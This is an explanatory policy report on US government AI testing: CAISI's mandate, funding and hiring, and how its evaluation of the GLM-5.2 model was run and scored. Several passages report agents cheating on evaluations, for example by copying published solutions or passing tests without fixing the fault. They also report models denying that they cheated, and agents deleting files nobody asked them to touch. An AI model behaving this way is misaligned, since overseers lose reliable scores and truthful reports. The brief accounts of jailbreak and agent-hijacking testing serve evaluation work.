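# Government capacity to evaluate AI models, and the risk of relying on one institution for it

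## What government AI testing is and who does it in Washington

Government AI testing is the work public bodies do to find out what advanced AI models can do and what harm could come from them. The basic method is the model evaluation, a structured test in which an evaluator gives a model a set of tasks, then records and scores its output. In the United States, most of the unclassified expertise is in one small center inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory, which is part of the Department of Commerce. The center has had three names since 2023. This report calls it CAISI throughout, after its second name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

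### What an evaluation measures

On its home page, NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) defines evaluations as assessing and comparing how AI models perform on different tasks. This covers tasks from school algebra to breaking into a bank's network. Governments mostly want to know about a model's capabilities, safeguards and behavior.

A model's capabilities are what it can do when someone tries hard to make it succeed. To test hacking ability, an evaluator can put the model inside a sealed-off computer network with a planted flaw and see whether it uses the flaw to gain access. In biology and chemistry, the more useful measure is often uplift, the difference a model makes to what a person can do. The evaluator gives two groups the same task and lets only one use the model. If 30 people in 100 succeed with the model and 20 in 100 without it,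 the uplift is ten percentage points. A model can do very well on a biology exam and still give little uplift, perhaps because the hard part of the job is the laboratory work. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), CAISI asked for public comment on draft guidance for uplift evaluations by February 22, 2027.

A low capability score is harder to interpret than a high one. The model may lack the ability, or the evaluator may have phrased the task badly, allowed too few attempts or left out a tool that a real attacker would have. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, repeated attempts and computing time. Evaluators can't try everything, so a capability result shows only the minimum a model can do.

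Safeguards are measures to stop a model from helping with harmful requests, such as trained refusals and filters on its inputs and outputs. To test them, the evaluator acts as an attacker, rewording a forbidden request or hiding it inside an innocent one until the model complies or time runs out. How much skill and effort it took to break the safeguards is a more useful result than whether they broke, because determined testers often find some way through.

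Behavior is what a model tends to do when no user is steering it toward harm. It has become more important to test with agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves. An agent might delete files that nobody asked it to touch, or cheat on a test by looking up an answer it was supposed to work out. "Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations", a post on CAISI's research blog, covers this second problem. Cheating is a finding about the model's behavior, and it also makes the capability score unreliable, because the evaluator no longer knows what the score measured.

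The weight to give the capability and safeguard results depends on how people access the model. When a company runs a model on its own servers, strong safeguards can make up for a dangerous capability as long as they hold. But anyone can download and run the parameters of an open-weight model and retrain it to remove its refusals, so its risk depends almost entirely on the capability result. CAISI has assessed several open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, both from Chinese companies.

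### Why a government would want its own results

Developers evaluate their own models before release and publish many of the results, so a reader might fairly ask why civil servants should test the models too.

One reason for governments to test AI models is that the companies developing them have a stake in the results. A company about to sell a product chooses which tests to run, how long to keep trying and what to report. Even if nobody lies, the results can be biased, because a team under a launch deadline stops looking for problems sooner than a team without one.

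A government evaluator can also compare models by running the same tasks on rival models, and on foreign models whose makers have no obligations to Washington. Each developer tests with its own tasks and settings, so two companies' figures for "cyber capability" may not be comparable. Governments also have expertise that companies lack. People who have worked on chemical weapons or who track foreign hacking groups can tell whether an answer is dangerous or only sounds that way, and they cannot share much of what they know with a private firm.

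Finally, officials have to make decisions about AI models. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, to support evaluation when agencies buy AI. In 2026 the administration also imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* recounted. If officials have only the developer's figures when they make such decisions, they have to rely on the party most affected by the outcome.

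ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) compares AI testing to car safety testing. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with dummies inside into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. AI testing differs in two ways. First, CAISI sets no rules that companies must follow. Second, anyone can buy a car and crash it, but an unreleased model exists only on its developer's computers, so pre-deployment testing (evaluation before release) requires the developer to give the evaluator access.

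There are also serious objections to government testing. Developers know their models better than outsiders do and have far more computing power to test them with. A weak official test may be worse than none, because if it wrongly clears a model, that result has the government's authority behind it. Governments are not neutral either, since they may want their own country's industry to win and may not welcome bad news about a company they favor. There is still a good argument for independent results, but it supports government testing only if the people who run the tests are competent, get proper access and can report what they find.

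### CAISI's tasks and its legal position

NIST describes CAISI as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and joint research on commercial AI systems, and lists six tasks. Three of them are evaluation work:

- CAISI makes voluntary agreements with AI developers and evaluators, and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may endanger national security. It is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the examples.
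- It assesses the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition.
- It looks for security weaknesses and malign foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden ways of making a system misbehave.

CAISI also works on guidelines and voluntary standards for the security of AI systems, and it represents American interests abroad against what NIST calls "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Its remaining task is to coordinate with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies.

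The list makes the same office responsible for measuring American models and promoting American technology, and these tasks could conflict if a measurement came out badly for an American firm. It also mentions covert behavior only in connection with adversaries' systems, although an American agent can cheat or exceed its instructions just as a Chinese one can. In practice, CAISI's research has gone beyond the list, as the work on cheating agents suggests.

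Any claim about how much depends on CAISI can cover only unclassified work. Agencies that handle secrets may run their own tests, and the public has little way of knowing how good those tests are. CAISI has most of the government's expertise that can be used openly with companies, outside researchers and foreign partners.

Companies give CAISI access to their models voluntarily. CAISI cannot demand a model, hold up a release or fine anyone. Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, wrote in July 2026 that nobody in the federal government or at the leading AI companies had a legal duty to listen to the center. At that time, the executive branch set the center's responsibilities, not statute, so a commerce secretary could rewrite them without asking Congress, and one has already done so.

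### Names and mandates, 2023 to 2026

- 2023: the Commerce Department sets up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST, following President Biden's executive order on AI. The year is the one given in EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, an online wiki entry.
- August 2024: the institute signs agreements with the developers Anthropic and OpenAI. It goes on to evaluate Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet jointly with its British counterpart, now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI).
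- June 2025: Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-establishes the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with a new list of tasks. It stays inside NIST, as NIST told its own staff and partners that month.
- July 2025: America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's policy program, gives the center a further mandate, which NIST summarizes as collaboration with leading American developers.
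- May 2026: the center reaches agreements with xAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, which NIST announced in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements cover pre-deployment evaluations and other research.
- Between September 29 and October 12, 2026, most likely: the center becomes the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. This is still its official name in December 2026.

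The exact day of the last name change is unclear, but it falls within a window of about two weeks. On September 29 President Trump signed an executive order that, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". NIST's long-standing topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), had its new title by the next day. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), published on October 12, uses the center's new name.

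In federal usage, "superintelligence" now covers AI of every kind, so the center's new name does not limit its testing to systems smarter than people. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explained that AI developers typically use the word for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Some agencies still write "AI". *AI by any other name*, Dickey's analysis for an association of privacy professionals, noted that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now.

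The June 2025 renaming carried more of a message. Days earlier, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) had reported a planned name that kept the word "safety". The final name dropped it, and Lutnick announced that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". Yet FedScoop, a government technology news site, judged that the center's main role was more or less unchanged. The center's tasks have changed even less since then. SSTI, a nonprofit that follows innovation policy, reproduced the 2025 list, and its first item matches today's almost word for word, except that "SI" has replaced "AI" and a reference to one NIST laboratory is gone.

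CAISI, the government's own testing staff, is easy to confuse with a consortium of companies and research groups that NIST also convenes to work on methods. The consortium began as the AI Safety Consortium and dropped "safety" from its name in May 2026. The National (2026) reported that it would now concentrate on innovation and adoption, with six task groups on measurement and evaluation.

### What evaluation capacity consists of

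Evaluation capacity is what a government needs to produce sound evaluations: staff, money, computing, access, tasks and authority.

Testing requires people who understand how models work and people who understand the danger in question, such as virologists or professional hackers. Few people are good at both. Transformer reported a widely held view that CAISI has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, and named Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on making models do what their developers intend. Testing also requires money, for salaries and nearly everything else, and chips, owned or rented, on which evaluators can run a model thousands of times or run an open-weight model that no company hosts for them.

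Access is the ability to use the model in the form the test requires. A capability test may require a version without the usual refusals, because otherwise the evaluator may accidentally measure the safeguards instead. Tasks are the test problems, with their answers and scoring rules. They become less useful over time. Once a problem and its solution circulate on the internet, a model may have learned the answer in training, and a problem that every new model solves no longer helps distinguish between models. Authority is the standing to carry out a test, handle dangerous or secret information, publish the result and get somebody to act on it.

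Strength in some of these parts can't make up for the complete absence of another. Skilled staff without access can only study what companies have already released. If a government has access but no skilled staff, nobody can use that access well. A team whose test tasks are outdated can still produce scores, but they will be meaningless. A team that loses the authority to publish can still do excellent work, but nobody outside the government learns from it.

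Budgets and computing are also easier to replace than staff and access to unreleased models. Congress can restore a budget in a single vote, and a government can rent computing within weeks. But a team that has left for industry may not come back, and a company that has stopped sharing its unreleased models has no legal duty to resume.

All this matters more when one institution holds most of a country's capacity to test AI models. If CAISI is weakened, it continues testing but finds less. If it is silenced, it continues to find things but cannot report them outside the government. If it is closed, its work will go undone unless other agencies, private evaluators or foreign institutes take it over. Weakening is harder to notice from outside than closure, because an evaluation that allowed a model ten attempts at a task can produce much the same kind of report as one that allowed a thousand.

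## How a government evaluation is made, from access to published finding

On June 16, 2026, the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight language model. CAISI finished testing it on July 8, and NIST put the results online on July 17, according to CAISI's summary (2026). The full report, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), describes the setup in enough detail for an outsider to follow every step of a government evaluation. The evaluators have to obtain the model, run it, choose tasks, draw out its best performance, score the output, look for mistakes, write up a finding and deliver it. A mistake at an early step rarely stops the work, so it tends to end up as a slightly wrong number in the final report.

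### Access to the model

A government can evaluate an open-weight model without an agreement with its developer. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. But CAISI also compared it with closed American models, and for the capability tests it used versions of Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without the filters that the public versions have. Only the developers could supply those versions, so the evaluation still depended on American companies' cooperation.

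That cooperation started with memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* said the memoranda set up a framework for the center to receive each company's major new models before and after public release. They also covered joint research on measuring and reducing risks, and the center planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memoranda as not legally binding.

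The May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also provide for testing before and after release. They allow work in classified environments, and evaluators from other agencies can take part. These agencies give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists that CAISI convenes. NIST said at the time that it had renegotiated earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives, and that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

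Companies still decide much of the access that evaluators get. NIST wrote that developers "frequently" provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so evaluators may not always get them. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what the company chose to share: models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected, early versions of its safeguards, internal documentation, and live scores from the classifiers that screen for harmful content. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. UK AISI got deeper access for a project on biological misuse, including unreleased safeguards and the written reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models. OpenAI set the terms in both cases, though the difference in access need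 not show favoritism, since the two institutes were doing different work.

A company can also refuse access. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). CAISI's access is voluntary too. The Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the 2024 agreements left out some frontier developers and did not provide for public transparency. An executive order of June 2026 asks companies to give the government 30 days with a new model before other trusted partners receive it. This review is also voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if major developers stay out or the review is too short to find the risks.

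### Running it

Once evaluators have access, they need a working copy of the model that behaves as it would for a real user. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers, using three kinds of Nvidia chip, rather than through Z.ai's online service or any other company's. It cautioned that tests through those services might give different results, especially for security and safeguards. A hosting company can add its own filters, and an evaluator then can't tell whether the model or a filter produced a result.

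An evaluator that runs a model itself has to make choices that the host would otherwise make. CAISI used a compressed version of GLM-5.2 that stores each of the model's numbers in 8 bits instead of 16. This saves memory but can reduce accuracy somewhat. CAISI chose it because Z.ai seems to serve the same version to its own users. It also used the developer's recommended settings, including how much text the model can hold at once and how much randomness goes into its answers. A wrong setting can make a good model look mediocre, and nothing in the output would reveal the cause.

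CAISI sent its tasks to the closed models through cloud services, which exposes private test material to computers it does not control. Running GLM-5.2 in-house avoided that problem and also kept the tasks away from a Chinese company. CAISI is researching more secure evaluations with OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes software for secure computation between organizations, under an agreement that NIST announced in *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*.

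### Public and private tasks

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to say what a test is for before choosing any tasks. The guide comes from NAAIMES, an international network of government testing bodies that includes CAISI and UK AISI. The evaluator defines the ability in question, looks through existing benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a scoring method) and checks whether each one measures that ability. Three benchmarks of school mathematics problems in the GLM-5.2 assessment had become too easy to separate the models, with GLM-5.2 and the four models CAISI compared it with all scoring between 94% and 100%.

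An evaluator who chose the tasks after seeing the scores could reach almost any conclusion. In its May 2026 evaluation of another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance. The model appeared to match American models about two months old on the tests DeepSeek had picked for its own report, but on CAISI's tests it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

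Public tasks cost little to use and let others check the result, but models may have seen the answers. SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark, tests whether a model can repair real faults in 12 open-source software projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported that three leading models, each from a different American company, could reproduce the original human repair, or exact details of the problem, for some of the tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI has since examined that benchmark for faults as well.

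CAISI still used SWE-Bench Verified for GLM-5.2, but next to a private benchmark of its own called PortBench. A PortBench task gives the model a command-line tool (a program that people run by typing commands) written in one programming language, and asks for the same tool in another. CAISI then runs hidden tests on the new version. These are the scores that CAISI published, in percent, with standard errors:

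| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 41.7 ± 4.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6 ± 2.8 | 43.8 ± 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 60.7 ± 4.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0 ± 1.8 | 78.0 ± 2.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 89.6 ± 1.4 | 80.1 ± 2.5 |

GLM-5.2 was about 6 percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on the public benchmark and 36 points behind on the private one. Z.ai had rated its model's coding ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI replied that GLM-5.2 was significantly weaker on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6, which had scored 60% in May.

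Memorization of the public test may partly explain GLM-5.2's results, but CAISI's own figures are a reason for some caution. In the May evaluation, CAISI gave GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, 73% on SWE-Bench Verified and 41% on PortBench, almost the same scores as GLM-5.2. These scores don't show whether both models had seen the public answers or PortBench is simply a harder test that separates strong models from middling ones, wherever they come from.

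Outsiders can't settle it either, because they can't see the tasks. CAISI said in May that it planned to publish an in-depth description of PortBench, but the benchmark still got only two sentences in the July report. Every private test has this drawback, because publishing enough for others to check it also makes it easier to train for. NIST's separate AI Technology Evaluation program offers developers blind data and common scoring. Defense One (2026) reported that the program would start with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

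### Getting the model to do its best

Elicitation comes next, and small choices can change the scores. For the mathematics problems, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that told GLM-5.2 how to lay out its answer. Scores were 5% to 10% lower without it, so an evaluator who hadn't looked for the prompt would have made the same model look weaker.

Giving every model the same prompt treats them equally but can understate what some of them can do, because a prompt that suits one model can handicap another. When the aim is to find out what each model can do, NAAIMES recommends keeping the scoring identical and letting the prompts vary. However, an evaluator can adjust a prompt so much that it works only on the particular test questions.

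For the software tasks, CAISI ran each model as an agent with the same basic set of tools and a fixed limit on tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. The limit was one million weighted tokens on PortBench and 500,000 on SWE-Bench Verified. Output tokens count in full, new input counts at 23%, and total input counts at only 2% because an agent rereads its earlier work at every step. For example, an agent that wrote 200,000 tokens, took in 400,000 new ones and read 10 million in all would use 200,000 + 92,000 + 200,000 = 492,000 weighted tokens, just under the SWE-Bench Verified limit. A model that could have solved a task with more tokens gets the same zero as one that could never solve it, so the results depend partly on the limit chosen.

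Refusals have a similar effect. CAISI ran the capability tests with the American models' filters off, but every model, including GLM-5.2, kept its trained refusals. If those refusals interfered with a task, GLM-5.2's result understates what someone could do with the model after removing them.

For the safeguard tests, CAISI instead tested the American models with their filters on, as the public gets them. It added no filters to GLM-5.2, because people who run the model themselves would normally have none.

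### Scoring

Scoring turns thousands of outputs into a few numbers, and software does nearly all of it. On coding tasks, the scorer runs tests on the model's code. On open-ended questions, a second language model often grades the answer against a list of points. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced draft guidance from CAISI, said that automated testing can't meet every objective but recommended it where time, expertise or money is short. NAAIMES warns that automation draws evaluators toward abilities that software can score easily, and recommends comparing a sample of automatic grades with human ones.

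Automatic tests can reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. When OpenAI had engineers review 138 SWE-Bench Verified problems that one of its models often failed, they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected correct repairs because they required a particular function name that the problem didn't specify. Others checked for features that the problem didn't ask for. These problems were the most likely to be faulty, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. Still, because some tests reject correct repairs, a score of 100% would be more a reason for suspicion than evidence of skill.

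CAISI's biology test for safeguards measures how often a model answers sensitive questions and how much relevant detail it gives, but not whether the detail is correct. The test therefore shows how willing a model is to help, but it counts a wrong answer the same as a correct answer that could be dangerous.

Benchmark scores also depend partly on chance, because a benchmark contains only a sample of the possible questions. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, written by CAISI and the agency's computing laboratory, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's exact questions from its accuracy on all similar questions, which is less certain. It compares 22 models and finds pairs that differed clearly on one benchmark's own questions but not on the wider set. Officials nearly always want to know about the wider set, such as whether a model is good at software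 work in general and not only at the tasks in PortBench.

### One scale for models and tasks

Nine benchmarks give nine scores, and they can't simply be averaged, since ten points on an easy test mean something different from ten points on a hard one. CAISI combines them with item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for human exams. It gives every model an ability and every task a difficulty, both on the same scale. In the units of CAISI's charts, the chance that a model solves a task is:

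P(solve) = 1 / (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability)/400))

If ability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 1/2. The formula is simpler when written as odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, which equal 10^((ability − difficulty)/400). Adding 400 points to a model's ability therefore multiplies its odds by ten on every task. Even odds become 10 to 1, so a 50% chance of success rises to about 91%. A 10% chance rises to about 53%, and a 90% chance to about 99%.

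The models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties aren't known beforehand, so a computer searches for the values that best match the table of which models solved which tasks. For GLM-5.2's overall score, CAISI fitted 35 models on 15 benchmarks, some of them older. In May, CAISI had scored GPT-5.5 at 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task where DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance.

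The scale also gives a better view of the PortBench result, because the same difference in ability produces a smaller percentage-point gap near the top of a test. If each benchmark is treated, roughly, as a single task of fixed difficulty, GLM-5.2 is about 58 points on this scale behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, and 278 behind on PortBench, which is private. The gap with Mythos Preview grows from about 180 to 300, while the gap with Opus 4.8 is about 138 on the public test and 134 on the private one. GLM-5.2 therefore did worse on the private benchmark relative to two of the three American models, and the apparent widening with Opus 4.8 comes from measuring the gap in percentage points.

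The method has limitations. CAISI uses its simplest form, which assumes that a rise in ability improves the odds on every task by the same factor. Real models are uneven, and one that is good at mathematics and poor at software can get the same score as one with the opposite strengths. The scores also depend on how much weight each subject gets, and in May CAISI weighted them all equally. If a model has memorized a public benchmark, the formula counts this as ability, and a single private test like PortBench can only partly correct for it.

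### Checks for error

CAISI checked its GLM-5.2 setup mainly by repeating two of Z.ai's own tests, one on graduate-level science questions and one on mathematics. It reproduced the developer's scores, which makes a badly configured server unlikely and suggests that the compression did little harm. But both tests use short-answer questions, so they could have missed a fault that appeared only in long agent tasks, and there is no outside PortBench score to compare with CAISI's. CAISI also acknowledged that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, tools and token budgets.

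Cheating by agents is another source of error. CAISI's *AI models can cheat on evaluations?* counts any solution that defeats the evaluator's intent as cheating, even if it breaks no explicit rule, and notes that cheating puts models that work as intended at a disadvantage.

To find out how often this happened, CAISI used a language model to search the records of its past evaluations, and staff confirmed each successful case by hand. Some agents had looked up published solutions online. In one benchmark, agents found an answer left in a configuration file by mistake. On SWE-Bench Verified, OpenAI's o4-mini passed 5 of 498 tasks with changes that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the fault. Those 5 tasks make up one percentage point, which is less than the standard error on GLM-5.2's score.

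The effect can be larger. CAISI cited a finding by the company Scale AI that scores on some benchmarks fell by about 15% after it blocked the site that hosts many of the answers. CAISI's records also came from models from 2025 and earlier. In July 2026, CyberScoop reported that every model UK AISI had tested for cheating had attempted it, and that the models often didn't admit it when asked. CAISI counted many more attempts than successes, but a search tool can miss cases, and nobody knows how many. The GLM-5.2 report gives no figure for cheating.

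### The written finding and its readers

Evaluators have to turn scores into statements that an official can use, without losing the conditions behind them. In its report on GLM-5.2, CAISI gave its overall judgment on each topic, its own results and the developer's claims, and commented where its results and those claims disagreed. It concluded that GLM-5.2 was "probably" the most capable open-weight model at its release and about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, an American model from December 2025, which put it roughly six months behind. CAISI judged the model's hacking abilities separately, and somewhat more favorably.

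The findings on safeguards were mixed. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the agent reads. None of the publicly known attacks worked on GLM-5.2. When CAISI used an automated system to develop new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. These results show only how easy GLM-5.2 is to misuse through prompts before anyone removes its safeguards.

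People tend to leave out conditions like these when they repeat the headline. "Six months behind" is a position on a fitted line, and it depends on the benchmarks, the weights and the token budgets. An official who remembers only the number of months will probably think it is much more certain than it is.

The assessment took 22 days from the model's release, and NIST published it nine days later. The report is dated July 8 but quotes Z.ai's market value as of July 17, so somebody was still editing it on the day it came out. By then anyone could have been running GLM-5.2 for a month. With an open-weight model, a finding can warn people and inform policy, but it can't affect the release.

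Pre-deployment testing can affect a release, because the developer still has time to fix what the evaluators find. Developers receive feedback and other agencies can take part through the taskforce, but the public sees much less of this work, and some of it may be classified. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not require anyone to publish results. In November, the latest assessment on CAISI's page at NIST was still the one of GLM-5.2. Readers couldn't tell from the page whether CAISI had tested nothing since July or had tested a great deal and kept the results inside the government.

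## What the work costs and who can be hired to do it

NIST measures CAISI's output by the number of reports it publishes, so a quick check of one model counts the same as a long study. In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, NIST expects the center to publish four reports on leading AI models in fiscal 2027, which began on October 1, 2026, if its budget stays the same. With the larger budget NIST has requested from Congress, it expects eight, rising to 12 a year by 2029.

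### Why sources give both $10 million and $15 million

CAISI's $10 million comes from Congress. Federal Budget IQ, which tracks federal spending, quotes the agreement behind the fiscal 2026 budget as giving "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI research and "up to" $10 million to expand that research through CAISI. NIST could therefore spend less than $10 million on the center and still keep to the agreement. President Trump signed the budget into law on January 23, 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026). FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the center also received $10 million in each of the two previous years.

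The other $5 million comes from a $10 million loan to CAISI from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects across the government. The loan is spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026, and Transformer adds half of it to the appropriation to get about $15 million for fiscal 2026.

The split may not be even. NIST's accounts show a $4.3 million transfer in fiscal 2025 from the General Services Administration, which houses the fund, and no such transfer in 2026. The entry is labeled only "IT modernization", so the money is probably from the loan but may not be. More importantly, fiscal 2026 ended on September 30. Unless CAISI has some of the loan left, it is now running on about $10 million a year rather than $15 million.

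### The request for 2027

The administration asked for $27 million for CAISI in fiscal 2027, an increase of $16 million over a base of $11 million. About $11 million of the increase is for rapid testing of American and foreign models, and the other $5 million is for research and published evaluations. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives the total as $28 million, but that figure seems to include an inflation adjustment of about $0.9 million that applies to all of NIST's AI work.

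CAISI's was the only program increase in NIST's budget request. The agency's total would fall from $1.85 billion to $854 million, mostly because one-time projects chosen by Congress would end and a program for small manufacturers would close. NIST's biotechnology research would lose 35% of its funding, although biological weapons are one of the main dangers CAISI tests for. The cuts would leave CAISI with fewer specialists elsewhere in the agency to consult.

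In April, a group of House members urged the budget committees to fund NIST's AI work in full (*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, 2026). The House Appropriations Committee then adopted its bill covering NIST by 32 votes to 28 (University of Washington, *CJS Bill Clears House Appropriations Committee*). The bill would give NIST's laboratory programs $725.4 million, slightly less than the $729.2 million requested. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own bill on November 12. The committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST and no separate figure for CAISI.

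Neither bill had become law by early December. NIST has been operating under a stopgap law that runs to December 11 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520*, 2026). Stopgap laws generally hold agencies to the previous year's rate of spending and bar new projects, so CAISI can't yet count on any of the extra $16 million.

### A model of what CAISI should cost

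The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has published the most detailed estimate of what CAISI needs. It listed the center's tasks under the AI Action Plan and its 2025 mandate, estimated the staff each would need, and checked the result against UK AISI and other evaluators. It also estimated the cost of two versions of the center.

The limited version costs $26 million a year. It could test new American and foreign models for the most serious risks and write basic standards, but it would have little time for industry or foreign partners. The equipped version costs $84 million and could do every task. It would run more evaluations more often, help the intelligence agencies decide what to find out about foreign AI projects, and help set up a center where banks and utilities report AI-enabled attacks. The requested $27 million would pay for roughly the limited version.

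Most of the cost is people. IFP starts with a salary of $195,200 and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits and the running costs of a NIST laboratory, which gives about $350,000 per technical employee. It adds 10% for other overhead. Outside contracts and grants then come to 10% of that larger sum, and computing to 8% of it. The whole calculation is:

budget = staff × $350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18

Each employee therefore costs about $454,000 in total. Dividing a budget by that figure gives the number of staff it would support. The results below are this report's estimates, not IFP's, and assume that every employee costs the same.

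| Annual budget | Staff costs | Overhead | Contracts | Computing | Number of staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $84 million (equipped) | $64.7M | $6.5M | $7.1M | $5.7M | about 185 |
| $26 million (limited) | $20.0M | $2.0M | $2.2M | $1.8M | about 57 |
| $15 million (fiscal 2026 with loan) | $11.6M | $1.2M | $1.3M | $1.0M | about 33 |
| $10 million (appropriation alone) | $7.7M | $0.8M | $0.8M | $0.7M | about 22 |

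IFP acknowledges that applying the same salary to everyone is a weakness of its model. This overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers. The model may also count some costs twice, because its multiplier of 1.8 already includes a laboratory's running costs and it then adds 10% for overhead.

The computing figure looks weaker to me than either of these because it scales with payroll. A center with half the staff still has to run the same models on the same tasks, and one long agent test can use more computing than thousands of short questions.

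IFP also assumes that evaluation suites "can run for many years before needing major updates", which would let CAISI hire engineers early and move them to other work later. But the rapid rise in scores on SWE-Bench Pro is evidence against this assumption. If other tests become outdated nearly as fast, the $24.6 million IFP budgets for developing evaluations and standards, its largest item, will be needed every year and may be too low. CAISI could save money by sharing the work on chemical, biological and nuclear tests with the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security, as IFP expects it to.

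NIST's own plan implies a higher cost per person than IFP's model. The $16 million increase would create 34 posts, but NIST expects them to amount to only 25 full-time employees in the first year because hiring takes time. That is about $642,000 per year of full-time work, compared with $454,000 in the model. Some of the difference is equipment that CAISI would buy once. But if the higher figure held, $84 million would pay for about 130 people instead of 185.

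IFP wants Congress to raise CAISI's appropriation and the president to propose $84 million for fiscal 2028, which it says is about the price of one F-35 fighter jet. It also calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending on UK AISI as a share of the government budget. That comparison is not very informative, because testing a model doesn't cost ten times more in a country with a government ten times larger. The estimate based on tasks and salaries is better evidence, even with its faults.

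### Pay and hiring rules

More money won't help much if CAISI can't hire the people it needs. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources". He said recruiting for government is difficult in general and harder for people who can test AI models, because they could easily earn more at a private company.

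IFP's model uses the 2025 Washington salary for GS-15, step 10, the top of the standard federal pay scale. IFP considers GS-15 pay the minimum for CAISI's scientists and engineers and wants more for senior researchers. NIST, which has its own pay grades, budgeted lower salaries in its request, with $143,913 for most of the new technical posts and $169,279 for the more senior ones. At those salaries, it hopes to hire five AI research scientists, five evaluation scientists and two senior specialists in offensive hacking, among others. No job title on the list mentions biology, though other agencies may do some of that work.

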